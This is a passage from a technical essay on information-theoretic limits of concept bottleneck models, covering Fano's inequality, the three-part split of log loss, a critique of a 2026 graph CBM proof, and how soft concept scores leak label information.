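bits. If the model was wrong, naming the right species among the other M − 1 takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits more. So

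$$H(Y \mid \hat Y) \le h(e) + e\log_2(M-1).$$

For 200 equally common species, H(Y) is 7.64 bits. At 75% accuracy, the error rate e is 0.25 and the right side of Fano's inequality is 0.81 + 1.91 = 2.72 bits, so the prediction must carry at least 7.64 − 2.72 = 4.92 bits about the species. By the data processing inequality, the concept scores must carry at least as much. *Rethinking Fano's Inequality in Ensemble Learning* (2022) applies the same step to classifiers in general. Many texts use a simpler form of Fano's inequality, which replaces h(e) with 1 bit and M − 1 with M and gives a minimum of 4.73 bits here. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) calls this the standard form.

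A concept layer that carries less than 4.92 bits can't support 75% accuracy, however large the label classifier is. A layer that carries that much may still not reach 75%. Five hard scores can carry 5 bits, but they form only 32 patterns. A label classifier that gives each pattern one answer can therefore predict at most 32 of the 200 species and be right at most 16% of the time. Reaching 75% takes at least 150 patterns, which requires at least eight hard scores.

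The inequality is exact only if the model's mistakes are spread evenly over the other 199 species, but real models tend to confuse species that look alike. If the model confused each species with only one similar species, a prediction with 75% accuracy would carry 6.83 bits instead of 4.92. *Estimating mutual information in high dimensions via classification error* (2016) warns that the inequality can vastly underestimate the information present.

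Fano's inequality also applies to two classes, where knowing that a guess is wrong is enough to identify the right class. *Bounds on mutual information of mixture data for classification tasks* (2021) uses this form, in which the error rate is at least the e for which the binary entropy h(e) equals the remaining uncertainty, H(Y) − I(Y; Ĉ). This limits accuracy to exactly 80% for the single hard score and 87.6% for the pair. The limit for the pair is tighter than the 90.7% from KL but still well above the true 80%.

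### Log loss splits into three parts

Log loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the true label. Let q(y | ĉ) be the label classifier's probability and p(y | ĉ) the correct one, meaning the actual frequency of label y among cases with scores ĉ. Adding and subtracting ln p gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln q(Y\mid\hat C)\big] = H(Y\mid\hat C) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid\hat c)\,\|\,q(y\mid\hat c)\big)\Big].$$

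The first term on the right is the lowest log loss that any label classifier could reach with these scores. It splits further. The encoder computes the scores from the input alone, so someone who has the input learns nothing more about the label from the scores, and H(Y | X, Ĉ) = H(Y | X). Therefore

$$H(Y\mid\hat C) - H(Y\mid X) = H(Y\mid\hat C) - H(Y\mid X,\hat C) = I(X;Y\mid\hat C).$$

Putting the two together,

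$$\text{log loss} = \underbrace{H(Y\mid X)}_{\text{input}} + \underbrace{I(X;Y\mid\hat C)}_{\text{concept layer}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid\hat c)\,\|\,q(y\mid\hat c)\big)\Big]}_{\text{label classifier}}.$$

The first part is the uncertainty about the species that remains after seeing the photograph. The second is the information about the species that is in the photograph but not in the concept scores. The third is the label classifier's own error, whatever its cause. None of the three can be negative. Unlike the limits on accuracy and AUC, this is an equation, and it holds for any number of classes and any class frequencies, provided the CBM is strict.

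The identity is standard, and several recent papers apply it to other compressed representations. *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026) proves that the second term equals the extra log loss that a representation adds for the best possible classifier. *TransX Technical Report* (2026) derives the full split for a recommendation system that compresses each user's history. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) discusses the split for a language model that predicts the next word from a summary of the text so far.

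*Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) gives a small example that separates the terms. The target is a pair of random bits. If the input contains both and the encoder keeps only one, the encoder has lost 1 bit. If the encoder keeps both but swaps their order, it has lost nothing, and any error comes from a readout designed for the original order. If the input contains only one of the bits and the encoder copies it, 1 bit of uncertainty about the target remains, but the encoder did not cause it.

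The two hard concept scores give a numerical example. With equally common classes, H(Y) is 0.693 nats and the scores carry 0.319, so no label classifier can get below 0.374. Suppose the photographs would allow a log loss of 0.200. The concept layer then costs 0.174. A label classifier that reads only the first score, and correctly reports 80% or 20%, has a log loss of 0.500, of which 0.126 is its own error:

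$$0.500 = 0.200 + 0.174 + 0.126.$$

If the same label classifier reports 99% and 1% instead, its log loss rises to 0.929, which is worse than predicting 50% every time. Its accuracy stays at 80%, the same as an ideal label classifier that uses both scores.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) proves a version of the split for a wide class of loss functions and shows why the second term can be large even when calibration is good. A model is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 70%, the event happens 70% of the time. In the paper's example, the input makes one class 90% likely in half the cases and 10% likely in the other half, but the model's score is always 50%. The score is perfectly calibrated because the class occurs half the time overall, but it has lost 0.368 nats of information. Adjusting the final probabilities can't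 recover any of that information.

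## A 2026 proof that tries to bound the label classifier from below

In March 2026, Niu and colleagues published a proof that assumes an upper limit on what the label classifier loses and derives a minimum for the prediction's discriminability. They conclude that on data where one class is rare, their concept bottleneck model has a higher AUC than black-box models, which go straight from the input to the label. The proof fails at several steps, and the data processing inequality gives the opposite ranking for ideal models. Their model did beat the networks they compared it with, so its advantage needs another explanation.

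### Molecular fragments as concepts

The graph concept bottleneck model (GCBM) classifies graphs, such as molecules or social networks. Each concept is a subtree, a small pattern that in a molecule is made up of an atom, its neighbours, their neighbours and so on, out to a fixed number of steps. In DHFR, a data set of molecules that may block a particular enzyme, one of the most heavily weighted concepts corresponds to a purine ring, which biochemists already knew to be important in such molecules. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same name for an unrelated model that classifies images.

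A program selects and annotates the concepts automatically. It lists every subtree in the data, counts how often each occurs in each graph, and ranks the subtrees by information gain, the mutual information between a subtree's count and the class. It keeps the best 64 for each of the network's four layers. The annotated concepts C are numbers that the program computes for each graph and concept. In the basic GCBM, these numbers come from the counts. GCBM-E, the more accurate version, uses a small language model with subtrees as words and graphs as sentences, and each number measures how similar the graph is to the concept in the model's internal representation.

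The concept encoder is a graph neural network, which repeatedly updates its description of each atom using the descriptions of neighbouring atoms. It learns to predict the concept values from the graph. A sparse linear layer, in which training pushes many weights towards zero, then predicts the class from those predicted values. Niu and colleagues train both parts jointly, using squared error for the concepts and log loss for the classes.

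### The argument, step by step

The proof concerns two classes, with class 1 much rarer than class 0. It runs as follows:

1. The annotated concepts separate the classes well, so KL(c) is greater than some threshold τ.
2. Training on the concepts brings the scores close to the annotations. Within each class, the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most a small number ε, in either direction.
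3. The scores therefore inherit the separation, and KL(ĉ) ≥ τ − 2ε.
4. The label classifier loses at most a small amount ζ, so KL(ŷ) ≥ τ − 2ε − ζ.
5. A black-box model trained on imbalanced data gives nearly the same outputs in both classes, so its divergence is close to zero.
6. Outputs are normally distributed with equal variance in the two classes, so a larger divergence means a higher AUC.

Niu and colleagues also cite the DPI, in the form KL(ŷ) ≤ KL(ĉ), just before they apply the limit on the label classifier's loss. The rest of their argument would be the same without this inequality, because it gives an upper bound on KL(ŷ) and they need a lower bound.

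The last step is correct if its assumption holds, because the AUC then equals Φ(√KL), as in the earlier equal-variance case. The other steps need more scrutiny.

### Small alignment errors can hide a large loss

Write p₁ and p₀ for the distributions of an annotated concept in the two classes, and q₁ and q₀ for the distributions of the model's score. Niu and colleagues start from a correct identity:

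$$\ln\frac{q_1}{q_0} = \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} - \ln\frac{p_1}{q_1} - \ln\frac{q_0}{p_0}.$$

They then average each term over p₁. The first two terms on the right become KL(p₁‖p₀), which is more than τ, and KL(p₁‖q₁), which is at most ε. The last term becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_1}\!\left[\ln\frac{q_0}{p_0}\right],$$

which is not a KL divergence. It measures the model's errors on class 0 but weights them by how often each value occurs in class 1. A value that is extremely rare in class 0 hardly affects the alignment error there, but it can dominate this average if it is more common in class 1.

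Niu and colleagues argue that the scores nearly match the annotations, so all these log-ratios are close to zero. They therefore replace the troublesome term with KL(q₁‖p₁), which is at most ε. The calculation then omits the model's errors on class 0.

A single yes/no concept shows what can go wrong. Suppose it is present with probability 0.01 in class 1 and e^(−1000) in class 0. Its divergence is

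$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{e^{-1000}} + 0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{1-e^{-1000}} \approx 9.94 \text{ nats}.$$

Suppose the model is exactly right in class 1 but predicts the concept with probability 10^(−6) in class 0. The alignment errors in class 1 are zero. In class 0 they are about 0.000001 nats in one direction and 0.00099 in the other, so ε can be 0.001. According to the proof, the scores keep at least 9.94 − 0.002 nats, but they keep only 0.08. The term that the proof replaces is 9.86 nats.

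No realistic data set could reveal this loss. PC-3, one of the two imbalanced data sets in the experiments, contains 27,509 graphs, so an event with probability 10^(−6) would occur in it 0.03 times on average. Both versions of the concept would appear never to occur in class 0. The loss would hardly affect AUC either, because the concept is absent from 99% of class 1 cases and the best AUC is 50.5% with either version. The normal formula would turn 9.94 nats into an AUC of 99.9%. So even if the lower bound on the divergence were correct, it wouldn't guarantee a good AUC without the assumption about the outputs' shape.

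The proof also fails for ordinary concepts. Suppose a hard score is 1 for 80% of class 1 and 20% of class 0, which gives a divergence of 0.832 nats between the classes. If the model's scores are 1 for 78.5% and 21.5% instead, every alignment error is below 0.0007 nats. According to the proof, the loss should be at most 0.0014 nats, but the divergence falls to 0.738, a loss of 0.094. The loss is this large because KL divergence between similar distributions grows with the square of the difference between them. An alignment error of ε therefore allows a shift proportional to √ε, and the divergence between the classes falls roughly in proportion to that shift.

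The assumption that training makes ε small is also unproved. The training loss for concepts is squared error, which compares values, while KL divergence compares probabilities. If the annotated value is exactly 0.5 for many graphs and the predictions are spread continuously between 0.499 and 0.501, the squared error is tiny but the KL divergence from annotations to predictions is infinite.

### A version of the alignment step that holds

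The step can be repaired if the annotated concept never gives overwhelming evidence for either class. Suppose the log-likelihood ratio ln(p₁/p₀) always lies between −B and B. For any function f of the concept value,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q_1\|q_0) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q_1}[f] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{q_0}[e^f].$$

This holds because the difference between the two sides is itself a KL divergence, from q₁ to the distribution proportional to q₀e^f. Now let f be ln(p₁/p₀). Under the annotated distributions, the average of f over p₁ is KL(p₁‖p₀), and the average of e^f over p₀ is 1. Switching from p₁ to q₁ changes the average of f by at most 2B times their total variation distance. Switching from p₀ to q₀ raises the average of e^f by at most e^B times theirs. By Pinsker's inequality, both distances are at most √(ε/2), so

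$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat c) \ge \tau - (2B + e^B)\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}.$$

For the ordinary hard score, B is ln 4, or about 1.39. With ε = 0.001, the repaired bound guarantees at least 0.68 nats, consistent with the 0.738 in the example. For the concept with probability e^(−1000), B is about 995 and the bound guarantees nothing.

Another repair uses a relaxed form of the triangle inequality. For distances, going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B, but this doesn't hold for KL divergence. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves a substitute for distributions in which every outcome has probability at least m. The divergence between two of them is at most a constant times the sum of their divergences from a third. The proof gives the constant as 1/(2m), but an algebra error makes this four times smaller than the correct value, 2/m. Applying the corrected version twice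 to the hard score, with m = 0.2, guarantees only about 0.007 nats, which is positive but about a hundredth of what the direct argument gives.

Neither repair covers normally distributed scores, because their log-ratios are unbounded. *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does. It builds on an earlier result that if two successive divergences are at most ε₁ and ε₂, the divergence from the first distribution to the last is below roughly 3ε₁ + 3ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂) when ε₁ and ε₂ are small. The paper derives the exact largest value. The loss is again much bigger than 2ε. For a normal score with variance 1 and class means 2 apart, moving each mean 0.045 towards the other creates alignment errors of only 0.001 nats but reduces the divergence from 2 nats to 1.82.

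### The label classifier's loss is an assumption

The proof requires the label classifier to lose little of the scores' divergence. Niu and colleagues assert in a lemma that the loss, KL(ĉ) − KL(ŷ), is at most ζ, that ζ is much smaller than τ, and that the model's structure and training guarantee this. They don't derive a value for ζ from the weights, the loss function or the amount of data. Rearranging the lemma's inequality directly gives the lower bound on KL(ŷ).

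The lemma also includes the claim that a larger divergence between the input concepts leads to a larger divergence between the outputs, which is false for a fixed classifier. Suppose the label classifier uses only the first of two hard scores. In one concept layer, the first score is 1 on 80% of class 1 and 20% of class 0, and the second is useless. In another, the first score is useless, and the second is 1 on 90% of class 1 and 10% of class 0. The input divergence is larger in the second layer, at 1.76 nats against 0.83, but the divergence between the classifier's outputs is zero there, compared with 0.83 nats for the first layer.

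Whether ζ can be small depends on what counts as the output, and the proof is inconsistent about this. It first defines the label classifier as a function whose output is 0 or 1, but later treats the output as normally distributed, which a variable with two values can't be. If the output is the class, the loss can easily be large. For the normal score with means 2 apart, answering yes or no at the midpoint loses 0.861 of 2 nats and lowers AUC from 92.1% to 84.1%. If the output is a logit, the loss can be zero, because a weighted sum with the right weights is sufficient when hard scores are independent within each class. The appendix also describes the label classifier as a layer with ReLU activation, whose output can't be normal either because ReLU replaces every negative total with zero.

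A result by Agarwal (2012), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, comes closer to the guarantee that Niu and colleagues wanted. It connects AUC to log loss without assuming anything about the shape of the scores. Applied to the concept layer, it says

$$\mathrm{AUC}(\hat y) \ge \text{best AUC from } \hat c - \frac{1}{\sqrt2\,\pi(1-\pi)}\sqrt{\text{excess log loss}},$$

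where π is the frequency of class 1. The excess log loss is the label classifier's own error, the last part of the three-way split of log loss. So a label classifier with nearly ideal probabilities must also rank cases nearly as well as its scores allow.

The guarantee weakens quickly as one class becomes rare. An excess of 0.0001 nats can lower AUC by at most 2.8 points if the classes are equally common, but by up to 14.9 points if one case in 20 belongs to class 1. At one in 100 the limit is 71 points, too large to guarantee anything. These are worst cases, so the actual shortfall may be much smaller. But the GCBM proof concerns imbalanced data, for which a general floor on AUC is hardest to get.

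### The argument against black-box models proves too much

To show that black-box models fail on imbalanced data, Niu and colleagues compare a model's outputs on all cases with its outputs on class 0. Write π for the frequency of class 1 and g for the output. Then

$$p(g) - p(g \mid y=0) = \pi\,\big[p(g \mid y=1) - p(g \mid y=0)\big].$$

When π is tiny, so is the left side, and the two distributions are therefore approximately equal. Niu and colleagues divide by π and conclude that p(g | y=1) and p(g | y=0) are also approximately equal. But the error in the approximation is proportional to π, so dividing by π makes it as large as the difference they want to rule out.

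A perfect classifier shows the mistake. If class 1 makes up 1% of the data, it outputs 0 on 99% of all cases and on 100% of class 0 cases. These percentages are nearly equal, as the argument requires, but the classifier's outputs for the two classes never overlap, and its AUC is 100%.

This calculation doesn't depend on the model being a black box, so it applies equally to a GCBM. If it were valid, it would contradict the lower bound claimed for GCBMs in the same proof.

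Niu and colleagues also give an informal reason for the failure. Class 0 dominates the average loss, so they expect a black-box model to learn features of class 0 and ignore those that identify class 1. Research on simpler models doesn't support this as a general rule. *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression* (Owen, 2007) shows that, under mild conditions, if the rare class has a fixed number of examples and the common class grows without limit, the intercept diverges but the other coefficients approach a useful limit. Changing the intercept moves every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect their order or the AUC. Glasserman and Li (2025) extended the result to a broad class of linear classifiers. Neither result covers deep networks, but both show that extreme imbalance alone need not make a classifier's outputs the same in both classes.

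### An ideal black box can't do worse

With unlimited data and an ideal training procedure, a black-box model that minimises log loss outputs the correct probability of class 1 given the input. This probability is sufficient, so it keeps all of the input's divergence, however rare class 1 is. For an ideal black box and any strict CBM with the same input x, the DPI then gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat y_{\text{CBM}}) \le \mathrm{KL}(\hat c) \le \mathrm{KL}(x) = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y_{\text{black box}}).$$

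The same order holds for AUC. As Agarwal notes, ranking cases by their true probability gives the best possible AUC, so a model that sees only the concept scores can at most match that AUC, and it does so if the scores are sufficient.

Human annotators of a bird data set may contribute knowledge that isn't in the photograph, but the GCBM computes its concept values from the graph. For a fixed set of subtrees, the annotated concepts are therefore another processed version of the input and can't add information to it, so KL(c) ≤ KL(x) too.

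Any real advantage must therefore come from how the models learn from limited data. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) analyses support vector machines and logistic regression with many input features, and shows that overfitting distorts the distribution of logits and harms the rare class more. A concept layer might reduce this problem, because every graph, whatever its class, gives the encoder many concept values to learn from. The network then doesn't have to discover useful features from a few class 1 labels alone.

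This explanation is plausible, but the benefit may not require a bottleneck. A black-box network could also learn to predict the subtrees as a side task and still use its full internal representation to choose the class. Lyu and colleagues found that adjusting the loss for class size is crucial for limiting the damage to the rare class. The experiments on imbalanced data include neither of these alternatives.

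### The measured advantage on two imbalanced data sets

Niu and colleagues tested GCBM-E on PC-3 and MCF-7, two collections of more than 27,000 molecules each. They compared it with a graph isomorphism network (GIN), a standard black-box design that the GCBM also uses as its encoder. They also compared it with GRDL, which compares the atoms' representations in each graph with a learned reference for each class. The figures are AUC in percent, with standard deviations across ten folds.

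| Model | PC-3 | MCF-7 |
|---|---|---|
| GIN | 84.6 ± 1.4 | 80.6 ± 1.5 |
| GRDL, the best baseline | 85.1 ± 1.6 | 81.4 ± 1.3 |
| GCBM-E | 88.8 ± 1.7 | 86.2 ± 1.3 |

GCBM-E's AUC is substantially higher than GIN's, by 4.2 points on PC-3 and 5.6 on MCF-7. But the results contradict the claim that black-box outputs are nearly the same in both classes, because GIN's AUC would then be near 50%. Under the proof's normality assumption, GIN's AUC corresponds to a divergence of about 1.04 nats on PC-3 and 0.75 on MCF-7, compared with about 1.48 and 1.19 for GCBM-E.

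The size of the lead is uncertain because the models were probably not evaluated in the same way. Niu and colleagues almost certainly copied their GIN and GRDL results from *Graph Classification via Reference Distribution Learning* (Wang and Fan, 2024), which introduced GRDL and reports the same AUCs and standard deviations on both data sets. Wang and Fan kept a separate test set out of training and saved the version of each model with the highest validation accuracy. Niu and colleagues mention ten-fold cross-validation but no separate test set. If they chose settings or stopping points using the same folds that they report, their scores would be too high. Choosing a saved model by accuracy may also have lowered the baselines' AUC, because accuracy depends very little on a rare class.

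Niu and colleagues also used an automatic search to choose the GCBM's learning rate, dropout and other settings, but say they left the competing methods at their defaults. They gave the GCBM's encoder residual connections, which carry information past a layer and often make deep networks easier to train. A fair test of the bottleneck would remove it and keep everything else the same.

The published procedure for selecting concepts takes the whole labelled data set as input and ranks subtrees by how informative they are about the class. If Niu and colleagues ran it once before dividing the data into folds, the labels of the test graphs influenced the choice of concepts. Running the selection separately on each training set would avoid this leakage.

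### No measurements of τ, ε or ζ

Niu and colleagues report no estimates of the proof's τ, ε or ζ, so their experiments can't show whether ε and ζ are small compared with τ. They do compare predicted and annotated concepts when choosing misclassified graphs for an intervention, but the required match is loose: a cosine similarity of 0.6, which allows an angle of about 53 degrees between the two vectors of concept values.

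The intervention gives a hint about ζ. On DHFR, Niu and colleagues changed GCBM-E's weights for two ring-shaped concepts but not the concept scores. This corrected 15 predictions and introduced 8 errors, raising accuracy from 86.1% to 87.0%. The trained label classifier may therefore have failed to use some of the information in the scores. But the new weights depended on which graphs the model had misclassified, and the evaluation included those graphs, so the gain may not carry over to new molecules.

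Another experiment tests whether the concepts pick out the right parts of a molecule. The two highest-ranked subtrees identified the atoms that determine solubility with an AUC of 91.2%, against 80.5% for the best competing method. This result supports the choice of concepts for that task, but it doesn't measure ε, because the method finds the subtrees directly in each molecule without using the network's predicted scores.

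The ablation tests, in which Niu and colleagues changed one component at a time, are more informative about τ. If the discriminability of the chosen concepts explained the model's performance, replacing them with random subtrees should hurt it badly. It barely did:

| Data set | Selected concepts | Random concepts | Different encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 93.6% | 92.5% | 87.7% |
| COX2 | 85.9% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
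| DHFR | 86.1% | 85.7% | 84.2% |
| IMDB-M | 53.1% | 53.0% | 52.2% |

Using random concepts lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 points, while the standard deviations across folds range from 2.4 to 4.3 points. Replacing the GIN encoder with another graph network lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 5.9 points. Niu and colleagues interpret the small drops from random concepts as evidence that selection matters, but differences of this size could be noise. They didn't repeat the test on PC-3 or MCF-7, where selection might matter more because class 1 is rare.

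The network's predictions of random subtrees may contain a lot of information about the class even if the subtrees themselves contain little, because a real-valued score can carry information that its concept doesn't.

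## Why real-valued concept scores can carry more than the concepts they name

The data processing inequality doesn't stop concept scores from being more informative than the annotated concepts, which don't appear in it at all.

### Two limits that are easy to confuse

In any strict CBM, I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; Ĉ), so the information in the scores is a true ceiling for the label classifier. It is tempting to use a different ceiling, I(Y; C), the information in the annotated concepts. After all, a model that sees only "striped chest" and "curved beak" shouldn't be able to do better than a person who knows those two facts about the bird. But this second ceiling needs an extra assumption, which the chain rule makes visible:

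$$I(Y;\hat C) \;\le\; I(Y; C,\hat C) \;=\; I(Y;C) + I(Y;\hat C\mid C).$$

The last term is the label information in the scores that the annotated concepts don't account for, which is the kind of leakage that matters for prediction. If it is zero, the scores depend on the label only through the annotated concepts (Y → C → Ĉ), so I(Y; C) is also an upper limit on the label information in the scores. If it is positive, the scores can carry more information about the label than the annotated concepts do.

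Leakage is therefore certain when the scores carry more information than the annotations, but it is still possible when they carry no more. Suppose the annotated stripe concept carries 0.40 bits about the species. A "stripe" score that depended only on beak colour might also carry 0.40 bits, so comparing the totals would not reveal the leakage.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines leakage one concept at a time. A score has task leakage if it contains more information about the label than its annotated concept does. It has inter-concept leakage if it contains more information about some other concept than its annotated concept does. Both definitions compare total amounts of information, so they can miss a substitution like the one in the beak example.

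### Complete concept sets

In terms of mutual information, a concept set is complete if

$$I(X;Y\mid C) = 0.$$

The second ceiling holds when the concept set is complete. The encoder computes the scores from the input, so I(Y; Ĉ | C) can't exceed I(X; Y | C), and for a complete set both are zero. The scores as a whole then can't carry more information about the label than the annotations do, although the stripe score may still contain information about the beak concept.

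*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) uses a toy data set in which the information lost by omitting a concept is easy to calculate. Each case has three independent numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative, and the label is 1 if at least two of them are positive and 0 otherwise. Three concepts, one for the sign of each number, form a complete set. If the third concept is left out, the other two still determine the label when they agree. When they disagree, which happens half the time, the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The two remaining concepts therefore carry 0.5 bits of information about the label, half of the label's 1 bit.

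No classifier can get more than 75% right from those two annotated concepts. The paper gives the maximum as about 83%, but the network it trained on them reached 75%. Yet a jointly trained CBM with only two soft scores was right more than 90% of the time, so by Fano's inequality its scores must carry at least 0.53 bits of information about the label. The CBM's AUC was 0.999, against 0.875 for the network that used the annotations. Each of the two scores also predicted the missing sign, with an AUC of about 0.75.

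Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) introduced completeness in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* to assess whether a set of concepts explains an already trained network. They called a set complete if its concept scores are sufficient for the network's prediction. To measure this, they trained a small network to map the scores back to the original network's internal features, then checked how accurately the original network predicted from these reconstructed features. According to *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022), the completeness score subtracts the accuracy of random guessing, so a useless set scores zero, and the same method can measure completeness for the true label.

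Unlike I(X; Y | C), this older measure applies to a network's own scores instead of annotations, and it uses accuracy. Judged by accuracy, the first of the two hard scores in the earlier example would count as complete on its own, although it carries only 0.193 of the pair's 0.319 nats.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept sets are usually incomplete. Annotating many concepts per image is expensive, and nobody knows in advance which ones a future task will need. Language models can propose concepts easily, but only ones that people can put into words, and an image model still has to recognise them in specialised material. Espinosa Zarlenga also notes that CBMs built this way tend to be less accurate than black-box networks. This is weaker evidence of incompleteness, because an encoder that predicts a complete set of concepts badly would produce the same gap.

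### How a score can name its concept correctly and contain something else

A one-to-one function loses no information, because anyone with the output can work out the input. If no two photographs get the same list of scores, the scores contain all the information in the photographs. In principle, a single real number could hold all of it. Even the 32-bit numbers that computers commonly use can each hold far more than the 7.64 bits needed to identify one of 200 equally common species.

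Concept training does little to prevent a score from carrying extra information. Suppose an encoder gives a striped sparrow a stripe probability of 0.999 if it has pale feet and 0.998 if it has dark feet. Both round to the correct answer, so concept accuracy is perfect. The concept losses are 0.001 and 0.002 nats, a difference so small that it barely affects training. But the logits are 6.9 and 6.2, which a label classifier can easily separate.

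*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti et al., 2022) shows how such a code can arise without anyone designing it, using a two-dimensional example. The data form four clouds of points at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is absent in the lower two clouds and present in the upper two. The labels, from the lowest cloud to the highest, are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so knowing the concept doesn't help predict the label. But an encoder that learns the concept has to score points by height, and the height also shows which cloud a point came from. A nearest-neighbour label classifier was right 85.6% of the time with the soft scores and 49.5% of the time with rounded scores.

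Leakage can occur even with a well-trained encoder. In another data set from Lockhart and colleagues, the concept is obvious in every case with label 1 and impossible to determine in every case with label 0. A calibrated encoder then gives scores near 0.5 only when the label is 0, so its uncertainty reveals the label. Label prediction was 99.7% accurate with soft scores and 51.9% accurate with rounded ones. Lockhart and colleagues regard this as a legitimate use of uncertainty and want to keep it. It is still leakage by the definition used here, because the annotated concepts don't contain this information about the label.

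### Predicting odd and even without a useful concept

In the best-known early demonstration, Mahinpei and colleagues removed every 4 and 5 from a subset of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, and used "is a 4" and "is a 5" as the only concepts. Both annotations were then always "no", so I(Y; C) was zero. They trained the encoder on these concepts alone, froze it, and trained a label classifier to tell odd digits from even ones using the two soft scores.

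The classifier that predicted odd or even from the soft concept scores should have got 50% right, but it got 69%, which requires at least 0.11 bits of information about the label. The encoder had never seen the odd/even labels, so joint training couldn't be the cause. Mahinpei and colleagues' explanation is that a soft score depends on how far an image lies from the encoder's boundary for that concept. This distance varied with the image's position along the main direction in which the digit images differ, and that position alone was enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy.

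They then replaced the concepts with random ones, each defined by which side of an arbitrary plane through pixel space an image falls on. The task used only the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. With one random concept, accuracy was 59% with soft scores and 56% with hard ones. With 100, it rose to 92% with soft scores and 78% with hard ones, compared with 99% for a network that saw the pixels. Adding meaningless concepts provides more information about the image even when the scores are yes/no, but real-valued scores provide it faster.

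Later work repeated the odd/even test in several forms. Lockhart and colleagues got 67% accuracy with soft scores and 50.5% after rounding them. *GlanceNets* (2022) credits the test to Margeloiu and colleagues and describes a version in which the encoder learns from real 4s and 5s before it processes the other digits.

### Recovering every feature from enough scores

Many recent CBMs start from a frozen image network that turns each photograph into a list z of d numbers, called features. A linear concept encoder multiplies the features by a matrix W with one row for each of its k concepts, so ĉ = Wz. If at least d of the rows are linearly independent, the features can be recovered exactly:

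$$z = (W^\top W)^{-1} W^\top \hat c.$$

The concept layer then loses none of the information in the features, whatever the concepts are. Converting the scores to probabilities loses nothing in principle, because each probability corresponds to exactly one logit. Even a linear label classifier can use this information, because recovering z is a linear operation, so a weighted sum of the scores can reproduce any weighted sum of the features.

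Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, worked out what happens when W is random and has fewer rows. They drew its entries from a normal distribution and asked how well a weighted sum of the scores can imitate a target w · z + b. Their bound on the average squared error is

$$\lambda_{\max}\Big(1-\frac{k}{d}\Big)\|w\|^2 \quad\text{for } k<d, \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0 \quad\text{for } k\ge d,$$

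where λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The proof rests on a simple fact about geometry. The scores can reproduce only the part of w that lies in the space spanned by the rows of W, and k random rows capture on average a fraction k/d of its squared length. With half as many random concepts as features, half of the squared length is already within reach.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets* (2024), also measure the loss from an incomplete set by the part of the ideal linear predictor that lies outside the span of the concepts. A few well-chosen concepts can reduce this part to zero. Any d independent directions also reduce it to zero, so a large concept set can have no measured loss even if none of its concepts is relevant.

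*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) shows with real images that concept scores can carry more than the concepts they name. When the encoder and the label classifier are both linear, their two matrices multiply into one. With enough concepts, the model is therefore an ordinary linear classifier written in two steps. Such a CBM got over 85% right on 100 ImageNet classes when its "concepts" were random strings such as "yeoxs", and did equally well with terms from Roman law.

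To fix this, Tapli and colleagues use a non-linear encoder, with a ReLU between two linear layers. With this encoder, switching to irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points, but accuracy was still roughly 60% on a task where guessing gets 1%. A non-linear encoder can't be merged with the label classifier into one matrix, but it can still pass on most of the information in the features.

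The training targets may explain much of this remaining accuracy. The method annotates a photograph with a concept by computing the similarity between a vision-language model's embeddings of the photograph and the word. That similarity is a real number, and it depends on the photograph even if the word is nonsense. Enough of these numbers can determine the model's entire embedding of the photograph. The nonsense set could then be complete, and an encoder that reproduced the annotations perfectly would have no leakage, because the annotations themselves would contain the extra information. I(Y; C) is a meaningful ceiling only if C records whether each concept is present and nothing more.

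### Limiting the number of concepts behind each class

Srivastava and colleagues respond to their theorem by restricting the label classifier. They define the number of effective concepts (NEC) as the average number of non-zero weights per class, and recommend comparing CBMs at an NEC of 5. A person can check five concepts, and five random scores should be much less useful than five relevant ones.

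Their model, VLG-CBM, takes its annotations from an object detector that records whether each proposed concept appears in the picture. They compared it with Label-free CBM, an earlier model whose concepts also come from a language model, and with a concept layer with random, untrained weights. All figures are accuracies at an NEC of 5.

| Data set and image network | Random layer | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
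|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

The limit works well in the first three rows, where random scores fall far behind VLG-CBM. In the last row, random scores come within seven points of VLG-CBM and beat Label-free CBM by 15 points. This is probably because CBM researchers usually use an image network, ResNet-18, that has already been trained to recognise these 200 species, so its features separate the species before any concept layer is added.

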